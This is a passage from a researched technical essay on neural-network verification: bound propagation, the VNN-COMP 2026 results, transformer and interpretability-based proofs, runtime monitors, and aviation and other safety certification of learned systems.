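For ε = 0.4, y is always positive, which proves the network robust. For ε = 0.6, the computed range of y includes negative numbers, so the method cannot prove robustness, although the network is still robust. The bound of −0.4 combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ to be 1.4, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ to be 2.6, and no input can have both values. The real minimum of y is 0.8. The network is robust for every ε below 1, but interval bounds can prove this only for ε below 0.5.

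Better tools track how each unit depends on the inputs. When x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 2.2, the graph of h₂ never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends. Replacing h₂ with that line gives a lower bound for y that is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. The smallest value of that sum is 0.7, which proves robustness for ε = 0.6 in one pass.

### Exact answers and their cost

When the bounds are too loose, a tool can divide the problem into smaller ones, a method called branch and bound. In the example, it could split the range of x₁ at 2. For x₁ from 1.4 to 2, h₁ is at least 1.8 and h₂ at most 1.6, so y is at least 0.2. For x₁ from 2 to 2.6, h₁ is at least 2.4 and h₂ at most 2.2, so y is again at least 0.2 and the proof now succeeds.

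A tool can also treat a ReLU being on or off as separate cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. Otherwise h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8. Within each case the network is a weighted sum, so the answer is exact. But the number of cases can double with each hidden unit, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch and bound avoids most of them by dropping a whole group of cases as soon as a rough bound proves the property for that group.

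No known method avoids this growth for every network, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In one such puzzle, 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up one such unit per clause outputs 0 exactly when the puzzle is solved. A few more units can rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

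A tool that could always determine whether the network can output 0 would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy because it takes only one run of the network. These two facts make the search for a counterexample in a ReLU network NP-complete too.

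That applies to the worst case. VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verification tools, included 100 of these puzzles in 2026, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools solved all 100 within the limit of about 100 seconds each. ReLU networks also have a theoretical advantage over ordinary programs, because an exact tool for them always reaches an answer if it has enough time, while no tool can decide for every program whether it finishes.

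### What the tools can prove

The main track of the 2026 contest had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged a little over two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. Solving an instance can mean finding a counterexample, however, and α,β-CROWN did that 1,182 times. It proved the property in 1,982 instances, or 59%. These are its results on six sets of classifiers:

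| Classifiers | Parameters in each | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photos, using small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photos, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
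| Photos, VGG16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of those let only a single pixel change. Difficulty depends more on how many units could switch on or off within the permitted range of inputs, and on whether the network contains operations that are hard to bound.

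The 94% isn't a success rate for neural networks in general either. Almost a third of the instances involve the sentence classifiers, which are tiny. But the people who proposed several of the photo benchmarks removed cases that a basic method could prove at once, so the remaining cases are harder than average. The contest is also growing, which complicates comparisons between years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 main benchmarks, compared with 24 in 2026.

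Certified accuracy gives a better idea of what a proof covers for one network. Konstantin Kaulen supplied the 2026 contest with photo classifiers trained to be provable. One of them labels 83.5% of its test photos correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.0% for changes of up to two brightness steps out of 255. A network of the same design trained for changes of eight steps labels 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. seL4's designers gave up features to make their kernel provable, while training a classifier to be provable lowers its accuracy on ordinary photos. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, give this loss as a reason few people use such training in practice.

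Even a certified accuracy of 100% would cover only the test photos and their near neighbours. With 10,000 test photos and changes of two steps, these make up less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images. Most of the others are meaningless static, so the fraction sounds worse than it is. But a photo taken tomorrow will still need its own proof, whereas the proof of max covered every input.

### Transformers

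Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify because of a step called attention, which multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If q and k each lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at least 0 and also at least q + k − 1. When q and k are both 0.5, both bounds are 0, but the product is 0.25. An attention layer contains many such products, so the errors from using these bounds build up and cause false alarms.

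An earlier tool always used the same one of these two bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to choose between the two or blend them. This gave tighter results on most tasks when they tested it on ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with 140 tasks for each model. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, improved the handling of softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. They proved that the worst case always occurs when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its range, and that a tool needs to check only a small number of these combinations. Their tests used small image models.

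The largest language model with a result of this kind appears to be GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, but the result covers only the attention pattern in its second layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the output of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It tests whether the model's most likely next word would stay the same if the numbers representing the input words shifted by up to 0.002. This was certified for 20 of 50 inputs when the word was compared with all of its roughly 50,000 rivals, and for 45 of 50 when only the 20 strongest candidates were considered.

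This result is much weaker than it may sound. The shifts are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so it doesn't cover changing even one word of the text. It also isn't strictly proved, because it relies on an error estimate that Zhang and colleagues obtained by sampling and then doubled for safety. They searched 450 combinations of input and shift size and found no counterexample. Current language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as this one.

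### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Robustness proofs don't use any explanation of what the weights do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the weights implement, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of inputs.

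One way to prove this is to run a model on all 16,777,216 inputs, but each extra number in the list would multiply the work by about 64. The researchers instead worked out the method the models had learned. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. Part of this explanation let the researchers check a model's components separately. This proof took about four million times fewer calculations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3% over all inputs. A proof that relied more heavily on the explanation took even fewer calculations, but guaranteed only about 70%.

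The guarantee weakens because the explanation doesn't account for everything in the weights. What remains looks like noise, but a proof must cover the case where all of it pushes towards the wrong answer. If 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1 at random, their total is typically about 1, but the proof must cover a total of 10. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of worst-case errors as a key obstacle.

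Later work used the method mainly to test explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, a shorter proof or both. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to networks that had learned a kind of abstract arithmetic, and argued that earlier explanations of them were incomplete. People had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the first one's activity into simpler features.

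Zhang and colleagues show how a proof can also correct an explanation. Two parts of GPT-2, called attention heads, had looked like the same mechanism for spotting repeated names when researchers examined one input at a time. Zhang and colleagues proved that one head kept its focus on the same word in all 60 test sentences when the input numbers could shift by up to 0.0005. For the other head, their method could certify this in only one sentence.

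Compact proofs are more like the proofs people write about programs than local robustness proofs are, because they cover every input and use an understanding of how the system works. But so far they have worked only on very small models with simple tasks. They also bound only average accuracy, so a model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% may still be wrong on any particular input.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

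A formula can specify the right answer for max and for picking the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one for "the photo contains a pedestrian". A formula that gave the right answer for every possible photo would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so developers would not need to train one. Instead of a specification, they have a finite set of photos that people have labelled.

Local robustness avoids this problem by assuming that a tiny change to a photo never changes what it shows. That assumption is reasonable for a change of one brightness step in 255, but not for large changes, which can turn a 3 into an 8. Local robustness also does not cover the changes that matter most on a road, such as a pedestrian turning sideways or carrying an umbrella.

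It is even harder to specify what to verify about a language model, because whether an answer is harmless depends on who asks and what they do with it. The same answer about the maximum safe dose of a medicine is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone planning an overdose. Dolcetti and colleagues note that even identifying the properties to verify is difficult for models that generate text or images.

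The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show how researchers narrow such a problem until a tool can handle it. One of them is meant to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers took questions of this kind, generated paraphrases of each, and used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each group of paraphrases and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and most points inside it don't correspond to any sentence, so the 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples don't directly show how the classifier handles what users type. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

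This difficulty comes from the task, so hand-written software has it too. Programmers who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand in C could prove it memory-safe, but they would have no better definition of a pedestrian. The same is true of a hand-written spam filter or a program that ranks search results.

Some learned systems, on the other hand, have specifications as clear as any program's. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-known case, but VNN-COMP has others:

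- A network that predicts where a database has stored a record must be wrong by no more than a stated distance. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the set that includes these networks, some of which have tens of millions of parameters.
- A network that plans the output of power stations must keep the power entering and leaving each point of the grid in balance, within a tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 instances in this set, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples.
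- A network that steers a simulated drone must bring it back to a steady position from anywhere within a given region. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 conditions in this set and found counterexamples to the other 12.

The drone controller has only 275 parameters and six inputs. For a controller this small, a tool can prove a property over a whole region of states. Such a proof is much closer to functional correctness than a robustness proof for one photo.

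### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to store the extra 1. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, but if the computer does the subtraction before adding the 1, the result is 1. Graphics processors often change the order of additions for speed, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

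Rounding matters when an output is close to the boundary between two answers. In the worked example, a proof that y is at least 0.7 leaves plenty of room for rounding errors of around 0.0000001, but a proof only that y is above 0 leaves none. Engineers can prove a margin larger than the total rounding error, or use a tool that takes rounding into account. PyRAT, which came third in the contest, takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor.

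Rounding also caused trouble for the contest. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so they could mark one tool correct for proving a property and another correct for refuting it. In 2026 a counterexample had to respect the input limits exactly. If its output missed the stated limits by less than 0.0001, the organisers gave the tool its points but did not treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

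The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. Agate received most of these penalties, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A false claim of proof is more dangerous than a missing counterexample and harder to notice. On the small photo transformers, ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most instances with known counterexamples, so false proofs would rarely be detected. ACT lost points for wrong results on other benchmarks, so its score here is suspect.

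Most network verifiers report that a property holds without producing a proof that a small kernel could check, as in Rocq or Lean, so users have to trust the whole tool. Ladner and colleagues hope that the contest will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools written by AI. Claude wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances with no penalties, but nobody has proved its code correct.

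### Proofs about the system around a network

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about a network by placing a small conventional program, called a monitor, between the network and the equipment it controls. They then prove that the monitor blocks any unsafe command.

For example, a network might control a car's speed by proposing an acceleration every half second. If the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second each second, a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/10 metres to stop. The monitor accepts a proposal only if the car could still stop in time after following it for half a second. Otherwise, the monitor brakes.

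At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, and the obstacle ahead is 43 metres away. The network's output is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After half a second of that, the car would be travelling at 21 metres per second and would need 44.1 metres to stop, with only 32.75 left, so the monitor overrides the network and brakes. After half a second of braking, the car is travelling at 17.5 metres per second and needs 30.6 metres to stop, with 33.6 left, so it still has 3 metres to spare.

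The statement "the car has enough room to stop" is therefore an invariant, like the one in Hoare's division program. Braking preserves it, and the monitor blocks any other action that would make it false. The proof holds for a network of any size, even one that proposes accelerations at random. Quark's proved kernel limits what its unproved browser engine can do in the same way.

The proof assumes that the brakes work as stated, that the obstacle stays still and that the measured distance is right. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 metres per second each second, it would need 100 metres to stop. The distance is a bigger problem if it comes from a camera and a second network. If that network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor receives no report of an obstacle and lets the car accelerate. A radar that measures the distance to any solid object doesn't need to identify pedestrians,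 though it may also make the car brake for a drifting plastic bag.

Monitors work best when a simple rule can describe the harmful action. A program around a language model can provably stop it from spending more than £100 or deleting files outside one folder. It can't provably stop the model from giving harmful advice, because it would need another learned classifier to recognise such advice, and that classifier would also lack a specification.

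## What safety certifiers accept in place of full proof

Regulators approve aircraft and trains whose software nobody has fully proved correct. They ask for evidence that engineers wrote down what the software must do, then built and tested it against that description. The more harm a failure could do, the more evidence they ask for. Aviation has one of the strictest of these systems, and its regulators are now working out how to apply it to neural networks.

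### Assurance levels in aviation

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, issued in late 2011 and known in Europe as ED-12C. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Each level has a set of objectives, and under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 20-115D* (2017), developers should satisfy all of those for their level.

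| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A crash that kills most people on board | 71 | Every condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Some injuries, or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Inconvenience or slightly more work | 26 | No set amount of code |
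| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

No level requires a mathematical proof, but complying is still expensive. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. In a survey described by Hayhurst and Veerhusen in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many developers called the level A coverage requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

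### One requirement from text to test

Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise after landing, which presses the aircraft onto its wheels and helps the brakes. Raising them in flight could be disastrous. A simplified version of the rule on the Airbus A320 reads: "Deploy the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either both main landing-gear legs carry weight or the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots." A programmer might write this as:

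`if (armed && (weight || speed > 72)) return DEPLOY; else return HOLD;`

Engineers record a link from this line to the requirement, and another from the requirement to a broader one about stopping on the runway. They also trace in the other direction, so that every line of code has a requirement that explains why it is there. Then they write tests from the requirement. Four are enough to show the separate effect of each condition:

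| Test | Armed | Weight on both legs | Wheel speed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0 | Hold |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0 | Hold |
| 4 | Yes | No | 100 | Deploy |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and their results differ, so arming independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for weight, and tests 3 and 4 for speed. With ten conditions, 11 tests can be enough, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

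Tests 1 and 2 alone run every statement and produce both outcomes, which satisfies levels B and C. But they would still pass if the programmer had typed < instead of >, while tests 3 and 4 would fail. All four would pass if the programmer had typed 27 instead of 72, so engineers also test speeds on either side of the limit. A test at 72 knots with no weight on the legs catches this error, because the faulty program deploys the spoilers when it should hold them.

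Measuring coverage can also expose code that shouldn't be there. Suppose someone left in a line that deploys the spoilers whenever a maintenance switch is on. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test written from the requirements turns it on, and the coverage report shows that the line never ran.

None of this evidence helps if the requirement is wrong. In September 1993, an A320 landed fast on a wet runway in Warsaw. One leg of its landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the wheels slid on the water without spinning up. Neither of the two conditions the software used to detect a landing held, so it followed its requirement and kept the spoilers down until the second leg touched. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

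### Where proof can replace tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proof in place of some tests. For the spoiler function, an engineer would write the requirement as a contract, and a tool would prove that the code satisfies it for every possible speed. Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, since no test runs, so DO-333 substitutes four other checks, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

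- Engineers prove every requirement completely and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- They check that the requirements specify an output for every input. If one rule covers speeds above 72 knots and another covers speeds below it, nothing specifies what happens at exactly 72.
- They check that each output depends only on the inputs it should.
- They look for code that no requirement explains, by review or by some other analysis that is not formal.

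The check for unreachable code can't rely on proof. Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, which means no tool can find all unreachable code in every program without also raising false alarms, and DO-178C does not accept a tool that misses cases.

Airbus has used this approach on parts of the critical software of the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers write the detailed requirements as contracts, write the C code, and run a proof tool on each function. This replaces some tests of individual functions. The broader requirements are still in ordinary language, so Airbus tests the assembled software against them. It also examines the compiled code to check that the compiler has preserved the proved properties. According to Moy and Ledinot, the process takes less effort than testing each function, mainly because engineers can easily rerun proofs after a change. Their article comes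 from a tool vendor and from companies that had already chosen to use proof, so it probably describes favourable cases.

Dassault tried proof for a different purpose on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets, applying it to units of about 50,000 lines. A few hundred assertions state conditions that must hold even with abnormal inputs. Dassault used abstract interpretation to prove about 85% of them and deductive proof for the rest. It had previously justified them by hand because testing them would have been costly and inconclusive. *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, gives regulators and developers worked examples of three kinds of proof on one flight guidance system.

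### What a neural network cannot supply

Suppose engineers trained a network on recordings of landings to decide when to deploy the spoilers. The program that runs it would consist of a few loops of arithmetic on the weights. Engineers could trace those loops to a requirement that the arithmetic be correct, and could test or prove that it is. But no line would implement the rule about 72 knots, and the number 72 might not appear in the weights. A programmer can change the limit to 80 in ordinary code by editing one number, whereas engineers would have to change the network's training data, retrain it and find out what else had changed.

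Structural coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% coverage, because every input passes through the whole network. If someone replaced the weights with those of a network that recognises cats, the same test would run the same lines and still give 100% coverage.

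Other kinds of evidence used for conventional software also work for neural networks. Engineers can fix the weights, record exactly which data and settings produced them, and test the network against requirements for the whole system. They can apply DO-178C to the code that runs the network. They also need to check that the network gives the same answers on the aircraft's computer as on the training machine, since the two may round numbers differently.

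### The proposed substitutes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on inputs it was not trained on. A network that finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose illustrates this.

A defined operating domain and checked data partly replace the missing specification. Developers first define the domain, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. They then have to show that their training and test images cover it. If the domain includes snow, ten thousand images from sunny airports would leave a gap. Developers also check the labels, because a network trained on images with the runway marked in the wrong place will learn the mistake.

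EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. If the network makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, developers can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 1 in 3,300, because a network with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. At one image a second, an error rate of 1 in 3,300 would still mean about one mistake an hour. The calculation also assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the aircraft will meet, which is hard to establish for rare weather.

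Monitoring can reduce the harm from the mistakes that remain. If the network misplaces the runway on one approach in 10,000, and a separate check using satellite navigation misses one in 1,000 of those errors, a wrong position goes undetected on one approach in 10 million. This calculation assumes that the check is no more likely to fail when the network does. A second camera would be a poor check because fog could mislead both cameras. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, also asks how operators will detect a fall in performance after the system enters service, for example because conditions have become different from those in the training data.

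The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far worked case by case. Its first detailed example is a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a slow conventional calculation. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet its rules. The tool is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The case is unusually easy because the conventional calculation can presumably supply the right answer for any test input. Cofer works for Collins, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not claim that the method would be enough for more critical software.

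A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American standards bodies, is writing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft, describes a first edition that covers only networks trained on labelled examples and left unchanged in service, and only up to level C. The committee received about 1,800 comments in one ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

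EASA's own rules are also unfinished. It proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In June it released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). As of September, EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments, and a second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

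EASA has said it will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B, and the joint committee has not agreed on guidance for them. A network whose failure could crash an airliner therefore has no agreed route to approval. Britain's military aviation regulator is similarly cautious, recommending fixed models and a defined operating domain for early projects (MAA, 2025).

### Railways, cars and medical devices

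Railways give proof the largest role. The European standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, "highly recommends" formal proof at its two highest safety levels, though developers may use other combinations of methods if they justify them. The best-known example is the safety software of Paris's driverless metro Line 14, which opened in 1998. Engineers derived its roughly 86,000 lines of Ada from proved models.

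For cars, ISO 26262 sets four safety levels and recommends formal verification at the top two, but it relies more on testing and review. It covers faults in electronics and software, but a pedestrian detector can miss someone even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, works through an example, starting with which of the car's safety requirements the AI part must meet.

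Medical regulators have gone furthest in accepting learned systems. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for medical images. The software standard IEC 62304 requires a more rigorous process where a failure could do more harm, but for a device that reads images, much of the important evidence is measured accuracy. If a network finds 460 of 500 known tumours, its detection rate is 92%, give or take about 2.4 percentage points, which can be precise enough to compare it with a radiologist. This kind of evidence is harder to use in aviation, where the most critical systems must fail millions of times less often than this network misses tumours.

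### One failure in a billion hours

A failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Following DO-178C does not show that software meets this target, and the standard itself says that an assurance level does not imply a failure rate. Critics object that regulators infer a very low failure rate from evidence about how carefully people worked. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA similarly thinks the draft ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on measuring the finished model.

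Testing can't replace full proof when the permitted failure rate is very low, because the tests would take too long. If a program fails at random, on average λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, the test must be long enough that a program failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. This requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would need 342 years. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, and fixing the fault would produce a new program with no test record.

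Running two separately written programs would take about as much testing as before, because someone would have to show that their failures are unrelated. If they were unrelated and each program failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the programs may fail together more often than that.

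Defenders of the process point to its results. In 2013, Moy and Ledinot wrote that since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Large jets flew very roughly 40 million hours a year in that period, about 840 million in total. With none in that time, the rate of such fatal faults was probably below one in 280 million hours for all the software on an aircraft combined. If each aircraft had ten critical programs, the average rate per program would be below one in 2.8 billion hours.

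That is good evidence that the process works for the kind of software it has covered, but the figure overstates the process's success. Many of those aircraft carried software approved under earlier rules, and pilots and backup systems prevented some failures from becoming accidents. The record also excludes accidents caused by faulty requirements, such as the one in Warsaw. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that also met its requirements repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

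Airborne neural networks have no comparable record, and regulators can't assume that they will match conventional software's record, because tracing and structural coverage were part of the process that produced it. A learned system can build up its own record where the target is less extreme. There is about one death for every 80 million miles driven on US roads, so an automated car would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take about five years to cover that distance, provided the software stayed the same.

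## Comparing conventional software with learned systems

Airlines, railways and hospitals already rely on software that nobody has fully proved. Some people conclude that it would be inconsistent to demand more of neural networks. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody has proved most large conventional software correct.
2. Nobody understands such software as a whole.
3. Society relies on it anyway.
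4. A lack of proof or understanding is therefore no special objection to learned systems.

Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, argues that a neural network's inscrutability need not make it useless as a source of knowledge, and credits the idea to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Physicists have long used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, and they have learned from them even though some were inscrutable in practice.

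### Testing the argument

Little large conventional software has been proved to have strong properties such as functional correctness. The proved share of Linux, for example, is far below 1%. Weaker properties have been proved for more code. The static analyzer Astrée proved that the A340's whole flight-control program had no run-time errors. A small proved share can also protect a lot of code, as the 859 proved lines in the Quark browser do.

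The second premise is true if "understand" means predicting how a whole system will behave, but mostly false if it means explaining a chosen part. AWS's engineers, for example, did not foresee their 2025 outage, but they could trace and explain it afterwards.

The third premise is true, but people rely on software conditionally. They tolerate a game that crashes once a week, but for flight software, regulators want tests that trace back to each requirement, a reason for every line of code, and backups in case the software fails anyway. Even for ordinary programs, engineers can usually read the part that went wrong, change it and check the result.

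The conclusion follows only if learned systems have similar support. A patient can reasonably take a medicine whose mechanism nobody knows if it has done well in large trials. That doesn't make it reasonable to take another medicine with an unknown mechanism and no trials.

The argument defeats a blanket rule against using anything that nobody has proved correct or fully understood, because that rule would forbid Linux. It doesn't refute the objection that networks lack the other kinds of evidence, which is true of some networks but not others. Physicists can run a simulation on a problem whose answer they already know, and Collins Aerospace could compare its altitude network with a conventional calculation, but a company can't check a chatbot's medical advice against a formula.

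### What the critics and defenders claim

People in online discussions often reduce the argument to the remark that no one person understands the Linux kernel any more. The usual reply is that people can understand the kernel piece by piece, which they can't do with a neural network. For this to work, someone must be able to describe what a piece does without describing the whole system. Each unit in a network is simple, since it only adds up weighted numbers, but knowing this doesn't explain what the network is calculating, just as knowing how a circuit adds two numbers doesn't explain what the processor around it is calculating.

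In *Does current AI represent a dead end*, Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent 20 years on formal methods, turns this reply into a case against using current AI for anything serious. Engineers manage large systems through compositionality, the ability to work out what a system does from what its parts do and how they fit together. Boiten calls a network's behaviour "emergent" because the formula for each unit does little to explain the whole. Engineers therefore can't verify a network in parts, measure test coverage meaningfully or confine a repair to the part that was wrong. They can only test the whole system, and the tests can cover only a tiny fraction of its inputs.

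Some of this goes too far. Engineers can rerun saved tests after changing a learned system, and will catch some new errors that way, although Boiten writes that such regression testing is impossible. The main difficulty is that they can't tell from the change which other answers it may have affected. Researchers have also found some working parts inside networks, such as the attention heads in GPT-2 that respond to repeated names. And Boiten concedes that formal methods have struggled with emergent properties of ordinary software, including security and resource use. For example, the formally verified Verdi code ran out of stack memory.

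In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build each system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use, so they must have reasons that others can examine. Outsiders can also study the system's goals and design and measure its inputs, outputs and effects. For example, a lender's model might learn to rate well-dressed applicants as more creditworthy. Reviewers could reject that model without tracing its weights, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and an applicant could borrow a suit to get a better rating.

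This is a good answer to a company that claims its system is too complicated for anyone to question. But a reviewer can't predict from a network's purpose and average results which input it will get wrong next. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned methods are generally hard to understand, and says engineers have to design systems to support analysis. Kroll also calls using inadequate technology malpractice, so Kroll and Boiten might well agree about a particular network that nobody can validate.

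Boiten and Kroll disagree about randomness. Boiten points out that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so one correct answer on a test shows only that the system can produce that answer. Kroll replies that computers are deterministic and that engineers can make any system reproducible. Kroll is right in principle, because engineers can keep the random choices and the order of the arithmetic the same on every run, but they still wouldn't know what the system does when a user words the question slightly differently.

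Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, compare algorithms with people rather than with conventional software. People often can't report how they reached a decision, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. The researchers would accept from an algorithm the kind of reasons people give each other, without an account of its inner workings.

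In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that algorithms can be as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. The hidden processes in human minds are fairly stable and similar from person to person, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and vary with the data and goals behind them. An AI system may therefore make harmful decisions that no person would. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

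Hill's reply also counts against some conventional software. A program with an integer overflow might calculate a bill of −1,294,967,296 pounds, which no human clerk would do. Unlike with learned systems, engineers can often rule out such strange errors across a whole conventional program, for instance by proving that none of its sums overflow.

Ball argues in *On AI "Black Boxes"* that searching for a full explanation of neural networks is a mistake. Ball compares networks to markets, which arise from people's actions without anyone designing them. Ball also uses Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that for some systems there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them.

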